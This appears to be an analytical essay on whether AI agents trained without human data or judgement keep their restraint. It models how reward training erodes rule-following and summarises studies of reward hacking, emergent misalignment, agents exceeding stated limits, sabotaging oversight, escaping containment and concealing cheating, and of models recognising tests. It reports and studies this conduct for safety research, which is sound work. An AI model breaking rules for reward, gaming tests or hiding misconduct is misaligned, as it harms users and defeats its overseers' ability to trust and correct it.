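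An agent with *fixed weights* compares the value of the task with the importance of the rule, using weights its designers chose in advance. The more the task outweighs the rule, the more likely the agent is to choose the task. A valuable enough task can therefore outweigh any rule. The assistant would hand over the confidential document if the request were urgent enough, even if people never approved of that. The coffee robot's safeguard had the same weakness.

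A *learned* policy has no fixed exchange rate between the task and the rule. In each kind of situation, the agent chooses the task with probability

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has met that kind of situation, and *k* is the number of those times the task action earned the reward. *a* and *b* set the agent's starting tendency, as if it had already seen the task rewarded *a* times and conduct rewarded *b* times. If both are 1, a new agent chooses the task half the time. After ten rounds in which people reward only conduct, the probability of choosing the task falls to 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and after 100 rounds it falls to 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

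The value of the task does not appear in this formula, so in a familiar situation a more valuable task can't make the agent more likely to break the rule. In the numerical example, which has 144 kinds of situation, the learned policy eventually lost about a fifteenth as much growth as the best fixed weights. But in 20 of the 60 kinds where people never rewarded the task, it still broke the rule more often than the fixed weights did. In a kind of situation it had never met, it would fall back on its starting tendency unless it could use what it had learned from similar ones.

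Demski's agent could learn from people's objections only because social pressure could change its goals. The learned policy is just as open to change, so training it with different rewards can undo what people taught it.

### How long the restraint lasts

Suppose people have rewarded conduct every time an agent met a certain situation, and the agent then enters a sandbox that rewards the task every time. Brennan and colleagues measure how long the agent's restraint lasts in two ways. Its disposition *reverses* when at least half of its copies choose the task. The *first violation* is the first time an inspector, who checks one random copy each round, catches a copy breaking the rule. The table gives both measures for agents that start with *a* and *b* equal to 1.

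| Agent's memory | Rounds of human judgement | Task-only rounds until reversal | Task-only rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

An agent that counts everything takes a long time to reverse, because experience in the sandbox has to outweigh its whole record. A violation comes much sooner, because only one copy has to choose the task, even if the others still behave well. After 100 rounds of human judgement, the chance of a violation is 1/102 in the first task-only round, 2/103 in the second and 3/104 in the third. It rises to 11 per cent in the twelfth, and the chance that there has been no violation by the end of that round is 48 per cent.

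If *N* is the number of rounds of human judgement, the chance of getting through *n* task-only rounds without a violation is roughly *e* to the power −*n*²/2*N*. This chance falls to one half when *n* is about the square root of 1.39 × *N*. A hundred times as many rounds of human judgement therefore delay reversal a hundredfold but delay the first violation only about tenfold. Someone who judged the agent by its usual behaviour would still think it safe long after the violations had begun.

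Running many copies makes the first violation come even sooner, because each copy is another chance for one to occur. With *M* copies, all of them inspected, the waiting time shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of *M*. After 1,000 rounds of upbringing, a single copy of an agent would probably commit its first violation within 37 task-only rounds, while 100 copies would probably produce one within four. With 10,000 copies, a violation would be almost certain in the first round. A deployment that large would have been breaking the rule even among people, since the formula never gives a probability of exactly zero.

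After each round, the forgetting agent moves its probabilities a fixed fraction of the way (a tenth in the paper's example) towards whichever action has just earned the reward, instead of keeping a count. Even if the agent enters the sandbox with no tendency to choose the task, its probability of doing so after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half in the seventh round. No amount of earlier upbringing changes this. Forgetting also helps the agent keep up when people's standards change and recover quickly from a bad environment, but it means that the agent's upbringing must continue indefinitely.

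The same arithmetic applies when the sandbox comes first. An agent that counts everything and has spent 100 rounds in a sandbox would break the rule 99 per cent of the time when it first met people. It would need 100 rounds of human judgement to bring that down to 50 per cent.

The early violations depend partly on how large the model's penalty is for refusing a task people wanted done. In the basic version, a copy that refuses such a task leaves no successors. If it kept half of its successors, the fastest-growing lineage would never take the task action unless people rewarded that action more than half the time. An agent that followed this policy after 100 rounds of human judgement would commit no violations in its first 100 task-only rounds. Developers might therefore make restraint last longer by punishing unnecessary refusals less severely.

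### When a fixed prohibition does better

Designers could also make the task action impossible in certain situations. Brennan and colleagues compare such a prohibition with two learned policies. One starts evenly balanced, and the other starts with a strong leaning towards conduct (*b* = 10,000). The agent meets the situation 139 times. In the last column, the lineage dies out if no copy takes the task action when people reward it.

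| Design | Expected violations by one copy, if people never reward the task | Chance that 100 copies commit no violation, if people never reward the task | Chance that a lineage of 100 copies survives, if people reward the task 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, balanced start | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| Learned, strong leaning to conduct | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

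A prohibition does better when a single violation would be disastrous and its designers are right that the rule has no exceptions. It does badly when they are wrong, as when a rule against giving patients' records to strangers stops an unfamiliar emergency doctor from learning about an allergy. Such a mistake would probably do less harm in practice than in the model, because a company could amend the rule before it lost every copy. As Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, the model also leaves out options such as asking for clarification or deferring to a person, which would often be the best response to the doctor.

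Telling a language model never to do something counts as a prohibition in this sense only if the model's probability of doing it is actually zero.

### Small neural networks

Real AI systems don't keep simple counts, so Brennan and colleagues also trained very small neural networks. Each took in two numbers, the value of the task and the importance of the rule, and output a probability of choosing the task. The networks went through about 139 rounds in each of the 144 situations with simulated human rewards, then about 21 rounds each in a sandbox.

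Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward, while others learned by reinforcement, repeating their own actions that had earned it. The researchers also varied whether a network kept practising on examples from its whole history or saw only the newest one. The table shows how often, after the sandbox, each network chose the task in the 60 situations where people had never rewarded it.

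| Training | Keeps practising on old examples | Sees only the newest example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts which action earns the reward | 12% | Over 99% |
| Repeats its own rewarded actions | Almost never | 100% |

For comparison, the counting formula gives 13 per cent. Practising on old examples therefore accounted for most of the difference. This supports the suggestion by Byrnes's reader that developers should keep character training in the mixture permanently.

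The reinforcement network that kept practising did badly in a different test, although it looks like the safest of the four. When the task was worth twice as much as anything in its training, this network chose it 69 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the network that predicted rewards and kept practising. A network can therefore withstand a sandbox and still choose the task when the reward is unusually large.

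These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Brennan and colleagues say their results do not show that deployed language models work the same way. They propose an experiment that would give an open language model both kinds of training, in both orders.

### What happens to language models

Brennan and colleagues open their paper with an incident in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. They caution that the incident does not show how the agents acquired this behaviour. Controlled experiments are more informative because researchers can compare the same model before and after training.

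Reward training does not always weaken a model's restraint. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned mathematics or programming from rewards for correct answers. On five sets of harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech, the models' safety stayed the same or improved. They also prove that safety will not change if safe and unsafe ways of answering are equally likely to succeed at the task.

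Later training can make a mostly safe model unsafe if unsafe attempts succeed more often than safe ones. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's attempts are safe, and each round of training keeps only the successful ones. If safe and unsafe attempts succeed equally often, 90 per cent of those kept will be safe. But if unsafe attempts succeed twice as often, the ratio of unsafe to safe attempts doubles every round. It starts at 1 to 9, and after four rounds it is 16 to 9, so most attempts are unsafe. Mathematics problems rarely give a model a reason to harm anyone, so the results of Cho and colleagues are weak evidence about tasks in which breaking a rule helps the model succeed.

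Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a 4-billion-parameter language model on tasks of that second kind. In one, the model had to complete computing jobs using its own resources and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing stopped the model from exceeding it, and extra requests let it finish more work. Shen rewarded one version only for the amount of work it finished, and reduced another version's reward whenever it broke a rule.

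| | Before this training | Reward for work only | Reward for work, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Attempts that broke a rule and earned more than any permitted approach could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Average work score | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The version that learned from work alone was more productive, so a developer who looked only at its output would have seen an improvement. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, the model learned to break the rule, though more slowly. After 128 updates, it was doing so profitably in 97.9 per cent of attempts on this task.

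The penalty worked well here and also improved behaviour on some tasks with different rules, but a large enough gain from breaking a rule could still outweigh it. Starting the penalty after the model had learned to cheat undid only part of the damage.

#### Rewarding bad behaviour

In a sandbox, conduct doesn't affect the reward, but other environments can reward bad conduct directly and so socialise an agent badly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance, or for writing insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, another case of emergent misalignment.

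The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training, so such training seems to give some protection. It gave none when the researchers trained GPT-4o to copy examples of bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. If a model rarely gives malicious answers, the grader has few of them to reward.

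The damage could also be easy to repair. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers. A similar number of correct answers about health worked nearly as well, although some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully disappear. An agent that counted everything would have needed thousands of good examples, so GPT-4o behaved more like the forgetting agent. Tice and colleagues also found that documents added near the end of pretraining had a large effect, which fits this explanation. But GPT-4o may instead have kept most of its original good training and needed only a few reminders to return to it. Good dispositions would be fragile under the first explanation but durable under the second.

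#### Learning to cheat on coding tests

Few developers would deliberately reward bad medical advice, but many have accidentally rewarded cheating. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to exploit coding tests during training later misbehaved in unrelated safety tests. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in an OpenAI model that cheated on about 80 per cent of its programming tasks by the end of training. It gave no malicious answers in their main test, but it was more likely to give confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have, and to sabotage human oversight.

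Researchers have only partly reproduced the Anthropic result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming problems whose tests had loopholes. For instance, a program could pass by stopping before the tests checked it. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to use them under most training settings.

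Learning to cheat can spread to other behaviour, but it doesn't do so reliably. One model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was about 13 per cent. A comparison model that had the same training without the loopholes also behaved slightly worse than before. The largest of the four models misbehaved less than before in one version of the experiment.

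Golechha and colleagues also penalised a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which might be expected to protect earlier socialisation. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty seems to have preserved how the model described its work better than what it actually did.

Continuing to teach good conduct during reward training looks more promising. Anthropic reported in 2026 that adding exercises in good conduct to its reward training made its Claude models less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing a task. This fits the results from the small networks, where restraint lasted only when the lessons continued alongside the new training.

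## Why the risk is hard to judge early in research

The experiments on restraint used language models, very small neural networks and game-playing programs. The argument about unsocialised agents concerns a highly capable agent that never learned from people, which nobody has built yet. The danger of such an agent is hard to estimate for several reasons, some of which would remain even if researchers ran many more experiments on today's systems.

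### An agent without a design

How dangerous an unsocialised agent would be depends on how its developers build it. The coffee robot with a safeguard was harmless with one errand but dangerous with 10,000. An agent can learn from people's reactions if its reward depends on them, but not if its learning ignores them. Small networks kept their restraint only with continued practice. Ten such design choices, with two options each, give 1,024 possible designs, and a judgement that is correct for one design may be wrong for another that differs in a single choice.

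This is why Demski doubted that researchers could solve safety before intelligence. Someone who tries to assess the risk early lacks both data and a definite object to study.

In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3*, Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had had to prove that aeroplanes were safe before building one, or if parents had to prove that their children would be ethical before having them. He thought an AI's behaviour would depend so heavily on its experience that people would have to educate it to be friendly, and that even then nobody could prove it would stay friendly.

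The Wright brothers were more cautious than this comparison suggests. They measured the lift of model wings in a wind tunnel and learned to steer by flying gliders over soft sand before they added an engine. They had no proof that their aircraft was safe, but they made their early mistakes where they would probably survive a crash and could study the wreck.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he used to accept the Wright brothers objection. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, because a technology with over 100 million users is well past the Wright brothers' stage. He adds that governments can regulate a danger without knowing its exact form, as they do with rules on biological agents that apply whichever pathogen someone might use. This is a good argument for licensing and monitoring powerful AI in general, but it doesn't help us decide whether an agent trained from nothing would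 be more dangerous than one trained on human writing.

### Why a clean record can mean little

A weak agent gains little from harming people. If it can't forge a convincing message or tell when someone is watching, cheating will usually leave it worse off. A dangerous design and a safe one may therefore behave almost identically until they become capable.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 designs for an agent, and 100 of them would be dangerous once the agent became capable. Early versions of the safe designs behave well 99 per cent of the time, and early versions of the dangerous ones 95 per cent of the time. If the researchers test one early version of each design once, about 891 safe designs and 95 dangerous ones will behave well. A design that behaves well therefore has a 95/986, or 9.6 per cent, chance of being dangerous. The chance was 10 per cent before the test, so the researchers have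 learned almost nothing about the designs that behaved well.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety if the test gives dangerous agents a real opportunity to profit from harm. If only 40 per cent of the dangerous designs behave well, the clean records come from 891 safe designs and 40 dangerous ones, and the probability that a design with a clean record is dangerous falls to 40/931, or 4.3 per cent. The table also shows what the researchers should conclude if an agent behaves badly.

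| Share of dangerous designs that behave well early | Probability of danger after good behaviour | Probability of danger after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 40% | 4.3% | 87% |

If we assume that safe designs rarely misbehave, bad behaviour is much more informative than good behaviour. But safe designs may misbehave more often than this assumes, because weak agents also hurt people through confusion. If safe designs misbehaved as often as dangerous ones, neither good nor bad behaviour would help us tell them apart.

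Seventeen clean results on an easy test would roughly halve the odds that an agent is dangerous if the results were independent. But an agent that behaves well because it is too weak to profit from harm will do so in all seventeen tests for the same reason, so repeating the test lowers the odds by less.

Tests reveal more as an agent becomes more capable, until it can recognise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous agent that recognises every test could behave perfectly in all of them, which would push the share in the table's first column back towards 100 per cent. The best evidence may therefore come from agents of intermediate ability, which can benefit from misbehaviour but cannot yet hide it.

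Some current agents seem to be at that stage. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to conceal the cheating. People discovered the cheating anyway. These incidents weaken the claim that learning from human writing is enough to make an agent safe. But they can't show how an agent without that learning would have behaved in the same position, and Byrnes doubts that the behaviour of today's models is much evidence about later systems.

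### Choosing what to compare it with

The starting figure of 10 per cent was invented. An insurer can base a starting figure for a new driver on the accident records of other drivers of the same age. Statisticians call such a group a *reference class*, but there is no agreed one for unsocialised AI.

Kruel's respondents compared AI to very different things. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about giving machines a conscience, thought that demanding proof of an AI's friendliness was like demanding proof from a baby's DNA that it would never sin. The computer scientist William Uther thought of AI as a tool, which makes its users more powerful but has no motives of its own. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2*, Peter Bentley of University College London pointed out that humans have wiped out many other species, and concluded that people were the dangerous ones and that computers would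 be stupid to get in their way. Someone could equally read that record as a warning about what happens when a more capable species arrives.

A useful reference class would share the features that are supposed to cause the danger. None of the obvious candidates has them all.

| Comparison | Broad abilities | Learned without human data | Has had real opportunities for serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
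| Humans | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wild animals | Limited | Mostly | A few |
| Game-playing programs that learn by self-play | No | Yes | No |
| Agents built on language models | Yes | No | Some |

Most humans are tolerable to live alongside, which suggests that most capable agents would be too, but humans have both social instincts and an upbringing. Animals show that restraint can exist without human teaching, though natural selection gave many of them social instincts. Programs such as AlphaZero have done no harm because they could only make moves in board games.

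The choice of comparison matters more because early evidence is too weak to correct a bad one. Suppose one person initially puts the risk at 1 per cent because game-playing programs are harmless, and another puts it at 50 per cent because of what humans did to other species. The less informative clean record lowers their estimates to 0.96 and 49 per cent, and the more informative one lowers them to about 0.4 and 29 per cent. Even in the second case, their estimates differ by a factor of about 70, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

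This kind of disagreement seems to persist among experts. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety specialists. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewers met more opposition to such standard views than they had expected.

### What Kruel's respondents expected

Forecasting is also difficult because research can change direction. The answers Kruel collected between 2011 and 2013 are now old enough to compare with what happened. The table shows the years by which some of his respondents gave a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI being about as capable as people.

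| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

They were answering three different questions. Loosemore, Hall, Wang and Korb considered AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Demski considered "human-level" intelligence in general. Nilsson thought that phrase too vague and asked instead when AI could do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people.

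By late 2026 AI was better at mathematics than nearly everyone and wrote software at a professional level, so the middle estimates of Demski, Hall and Wang look accurate. Loosemore's was a little early. Korb's estimate of a 10 per cent chance by 2050 looks far too low for mathematics and programming, though he might still be right about some other part of the question.

The respondents did worse at guessing what kind of machine would succeed. Uther thought a machine could come to understand people only by interacting with them, because nobody had a mathematical model of humans to load into it. He expected this to be slow. Bentley believed an artificial brain would resemble a human one only if it had a very similar evolutionary history, and he wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Paul Cohen, who was trying to raise software "babies" in game worlds, thought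 nobody was close to building a machine that could understand what it read.

A system that learns about people mainly by predicting their writing fits none of these pictures. In 2012, people could ask whether a machine would have an upbringing, but ten years later they also had to ask whether reading about other people's upbringings could replace one. A careful assessment from 2012 might have been right about agents raised from scratch but barely applied to the AI that companies went on to build. If Ineffable's superlearner succeeds, whether a machine has an upbringing will matter more again.

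Predicted dates also turned out to be a poor guide to opinions about danger. Nilsson gave a 90 per cent chance that human-level AI would make itself vastly superhuman within five years, but only a 0.01 per cent chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction this century. One of Kruel's readers found the combination odd. Nilsson must have thought that even a vastly superhuman AI was very unlikely to kill everyone, but he gave no reason.

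Nobody can score that part of Nilsson's answer yet. Someone who expected a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a century, spread evenly, would have put the chance over the first 14 years at only about 1.5 per cent. Surviving those 14 years is therefore very little evidence of whether that person or Nilsson is right. It is even weaker evidence in practice, because both would expect most of the danger to come after AI became highly capable.

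### How recent forecasts did

Forecasters with much better information have also misjudged AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

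Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list of seven famous problems. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September.

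Todd blames his early errors on two mistakes. He did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so a system that still fails almost every problem may be close to solving most of them. The same could be true of dangerous abilities, so an agent that almost always fails a test for one may start to pass with little warning.

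Some forecasts were accurate or overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an especially fast route to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

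These results mostly concern how fast AI improves. They suggest that the early period, when tests need few resources and mistakes are small, could be much shorter than researchers plan for. A laboratory that expects thirty years to prepare but gets two will have to make decisions with whatever evidence it has by then. The results don't show whether an unsocialised agent would be dangerous, or whether such agents will overtake language models.

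### Too early to know or too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could have shaped the car industry cheaply, but it did not foresee smog or car-dependent suburbs.

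The choice between training agents on human data and training them from scratch is still easy to reverse. Few companies are training agents from scratch, and none has customers who depend on them. If one of these companies succeeds, factories, hospitals and software firms may build their operations around its agents within a few years. Anyone who then discovered that the agents lacked restraint would have to persuade all of those users to replace them. Javed claims that the big laboratories are already locked into language models, which would show how quickly a successful design can become hard to replace.

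The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an *evidence dilemma* that arises because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report is itself an example of this difficulty, as it covers research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to Todd, by April 2026 a similar measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had reached three hours.

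The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, similarly warns that governments may get clear evidence too late to use it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but science also could not have guaranteed the safety of many technologies that turned out well. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to study the risk more closely, but by itself it is little evidence of how large the risk is.

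### The Asilomar conference

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, other biologists worried that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. They also worried about bacteria that could make toxins or resist antibiotics. In 1974 Berg and several colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

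In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could restart if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought nobody should yet attempt certain experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into rules in 1976.

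Later evidence was reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules in stages, and decades of genetic engineering have followed without the epidemics that people feared in 1974. James Watson, who had signed the request for a pause, came to think the restrictions were unnecessary.

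Critics of early regulation can cite Asilomar as a false alarm. It also did fairly little harm, since the restrictions delayed some research by a few years and officials could loosen them as the evidence came in. The biologists sought that evidence themselves by designing experiments to measure the danger they were worried about.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The biologists' bacterium already existed, and a strain that survives poorly in the gut in 1976 will still do so in 1980. An AI agent can become more dangerous with each improvement, so a reassuring result may not hold for later versions. An agent might also recognise an experiment and behave differently during it, which bacteria can't do. The National Institutes of Health could enforce its rules by withholding grants, whereas Ineffable gets its money from private investors. Most importantly, biologists could do their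 work with the organisms sealed inside a laboratory. Silver and Sutton want their agents to learn from real users, instruments and markets, so containment would remove much of what they hope to gain.

One reassuring case also proves little about early warnings in general. In the 1920s doctors warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, but American officials allowed its sale because they had no clear evidence that it harmed ordinary people. That evidence came decades later, after several generations of children had breathed the fumes.

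### Why nobody should expect a watertight argument

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a deeper reason to doubt that argument alone will settle such questions. Nielsen, a physicist by training, takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously but has no strong view of its size. He contrasts the debate with the arrival of relativity, when experiments convinced almost all physicists that moving clocks run slow, so no lasting camps formed. On AI risk, he says, people change their minds about details but rarely about the main question, and he thinks this is often a sensible response to weak evidence.

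He describes three paradoxes that make a strong case hard to build:

- The most convincing argument would describe a detailed route to extinction. Publishing such a route would make extinction more likely, so responsible people keep their arguments vague, and sceptics then dismiss them for being vague.
- A sufficiently convincing warning changes what people do. If they avoid the disaster, the warning may look mistaken.
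- If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it. The routes that only a superintelligence could find are the ones nobody can describe.

Nielsen points out that these obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real, so they also prevent anyone from making a strong case for safety. He also dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make, and a single number can make them forget this.

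His second paradox applies to socialisation. Suppose warnings about unsocialised agents lead every developer to keep human data and human judgement in training. If no disaster follows, the public won't be able to tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed.

However, the paradoxes mainly concern proving or disproving that AI will cause extinction. A much narrower claim is that an agent trained without human data harms people more readily than an equally capable agent trained with it. Researchers can investigate that claim without publishing instructions for making a weapon or imagining a superintelligence's plans.

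### Wait, take precautions or run tests

People who accept all of these difficulties still draw different conclusions from them.

Uther told Kruel that making AI safe was worth the attention of a small number of researchers but was not urgent. The computer scientist David Plaisted said that AI's problems seemed so difficult that he was not worried yet. Waiting to work on safety does avoid some wasted effort. A safety researcher who worked out detailed rules for hand-written programs in 2001 would have found many of them irrelevant to language models. But waiting works only if evidence about the risk arrives while people can still act on it, and Bengio stresses how slowly governments and societies adapt.

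Others, including Bengio, would take precautions now. He argues that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the loss would be so large. He favours measures that don't depend on an AI's exact design, such as monitoring, tests for dangerous abilities, licences, audits and compulsory reporting. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. For example, a government that limits agents trained from scratch to narrow tasks can lift the limit later, but a company can't take back an agent's weights after publishing them.

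A third group would fund tests that could distinguish between the competing explanations. The earlier example shows when such tests are worth funding. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would prevent a disaster costing 100. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected loss without the precaution is 10 units, so the precaution is worthwhile. The less informative clean record lowers the expected loss only to 9.6 units, which doesn't change the decision. The more informative record lowers it to 4.3 units, less than the cost of the precaution, so the developer could reasonably go ahead without it.

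If the disaster would instead cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss after the better test is still 43, so no test of that quality could justify going ahead. Bengio and Uther could therefore agree on what every experiment had shown and still disagree about what to do, because they differ over how much could be lost.

The three conclusions can be combined, as they were at Asilomar, where temporary restrictions gave researchers time to run experiments. Tests also have drawbacks. Nielsen argues that practical safety work speeds up AI by making it more attractive to customers and investors. A laboratory that learns how to train good unsocialised agents to study them may also teach others how to build them.

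### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to train one agent design in four ways. Two versions would learn from human writing first, and two would start from nothing. Within each pair, one version's reward would include people's judgements of its conduct, while the other's would depend only on finishing tasks. Comparing the four would separate the effect of human culture from the effect of something like an upbringing. The well-known comparison between Go programs trained with and without human games measured only how well they played.

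Researchers would then put all four agents in the same simulated world, where the agents could sometimes gain by hurting simulated people. Sometimes the agents would have good reason to think nobody was watching. Researchers would repeat the measurements as the agents became more capable, because the competing explanations predict different trends. The table gives the predictions for agents whose reward depends only on finishing tasks.

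| Explanation | Agent trained from nothing, as ability grows | Agent trained on human writing first, as ability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes mainly from human drives such as dominance | Seldom harms people | Harms people at least as often, since it can learn human vices |
| Learning from people gives lasting restraint | Harms people more often | Continues to hold back |
| Search for reward wears restraint away | Harms people more often | Holds back at first, then harms people more often as reward training continues |
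| Outside checks do most of the work | Depends on the chance of punishment | Depends on the chance of punishment in much the same way |

The second and third explanations both predict an early advantage for the agent that learned from human writing, so researchers would need the later trend, not just a single measurement, to distinguish them. To test the last explanation, they would vary only the chance of punishment.

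Such an experiment would be easy to do badly. An agent trained from scratch may hurt people because it has not learned what hurts them. Researchers would first have to check that it can predict the injury, or they would mistake ignorance for indifference. They should match the agents by ability rather than training time, since human writing gives a large head start. They would also need to train each version several times, because small accidents early in training could explain one agent's behaviour, and even a thousand episodes with that agent are evidence about only one training run.

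Other tests could use systems that companies already have. Developers could record how a language model's restraint changes with each stage of reward training, and publish the results even when they are unflattering. They could also train models to different levels of ability on the same mixture of human text and reward, and see whether the more capable ones are quicker to exploit people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up ways for leading developers to report this kind of evidence. Without such reporting, outside researchers would have to rely on much smaller models. These are the least likely to gain from harming people, so their good behaviour is the least informative.

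Even a well-run comparison would cover only the abilities the agents had reached. If the gap between the agents widened with every increase in ability, researchers would have a strong reason to stop before the next increase. If the gap stayed small, they would have grounds to increase ability by one more step and measure again, but not to skip several steps.
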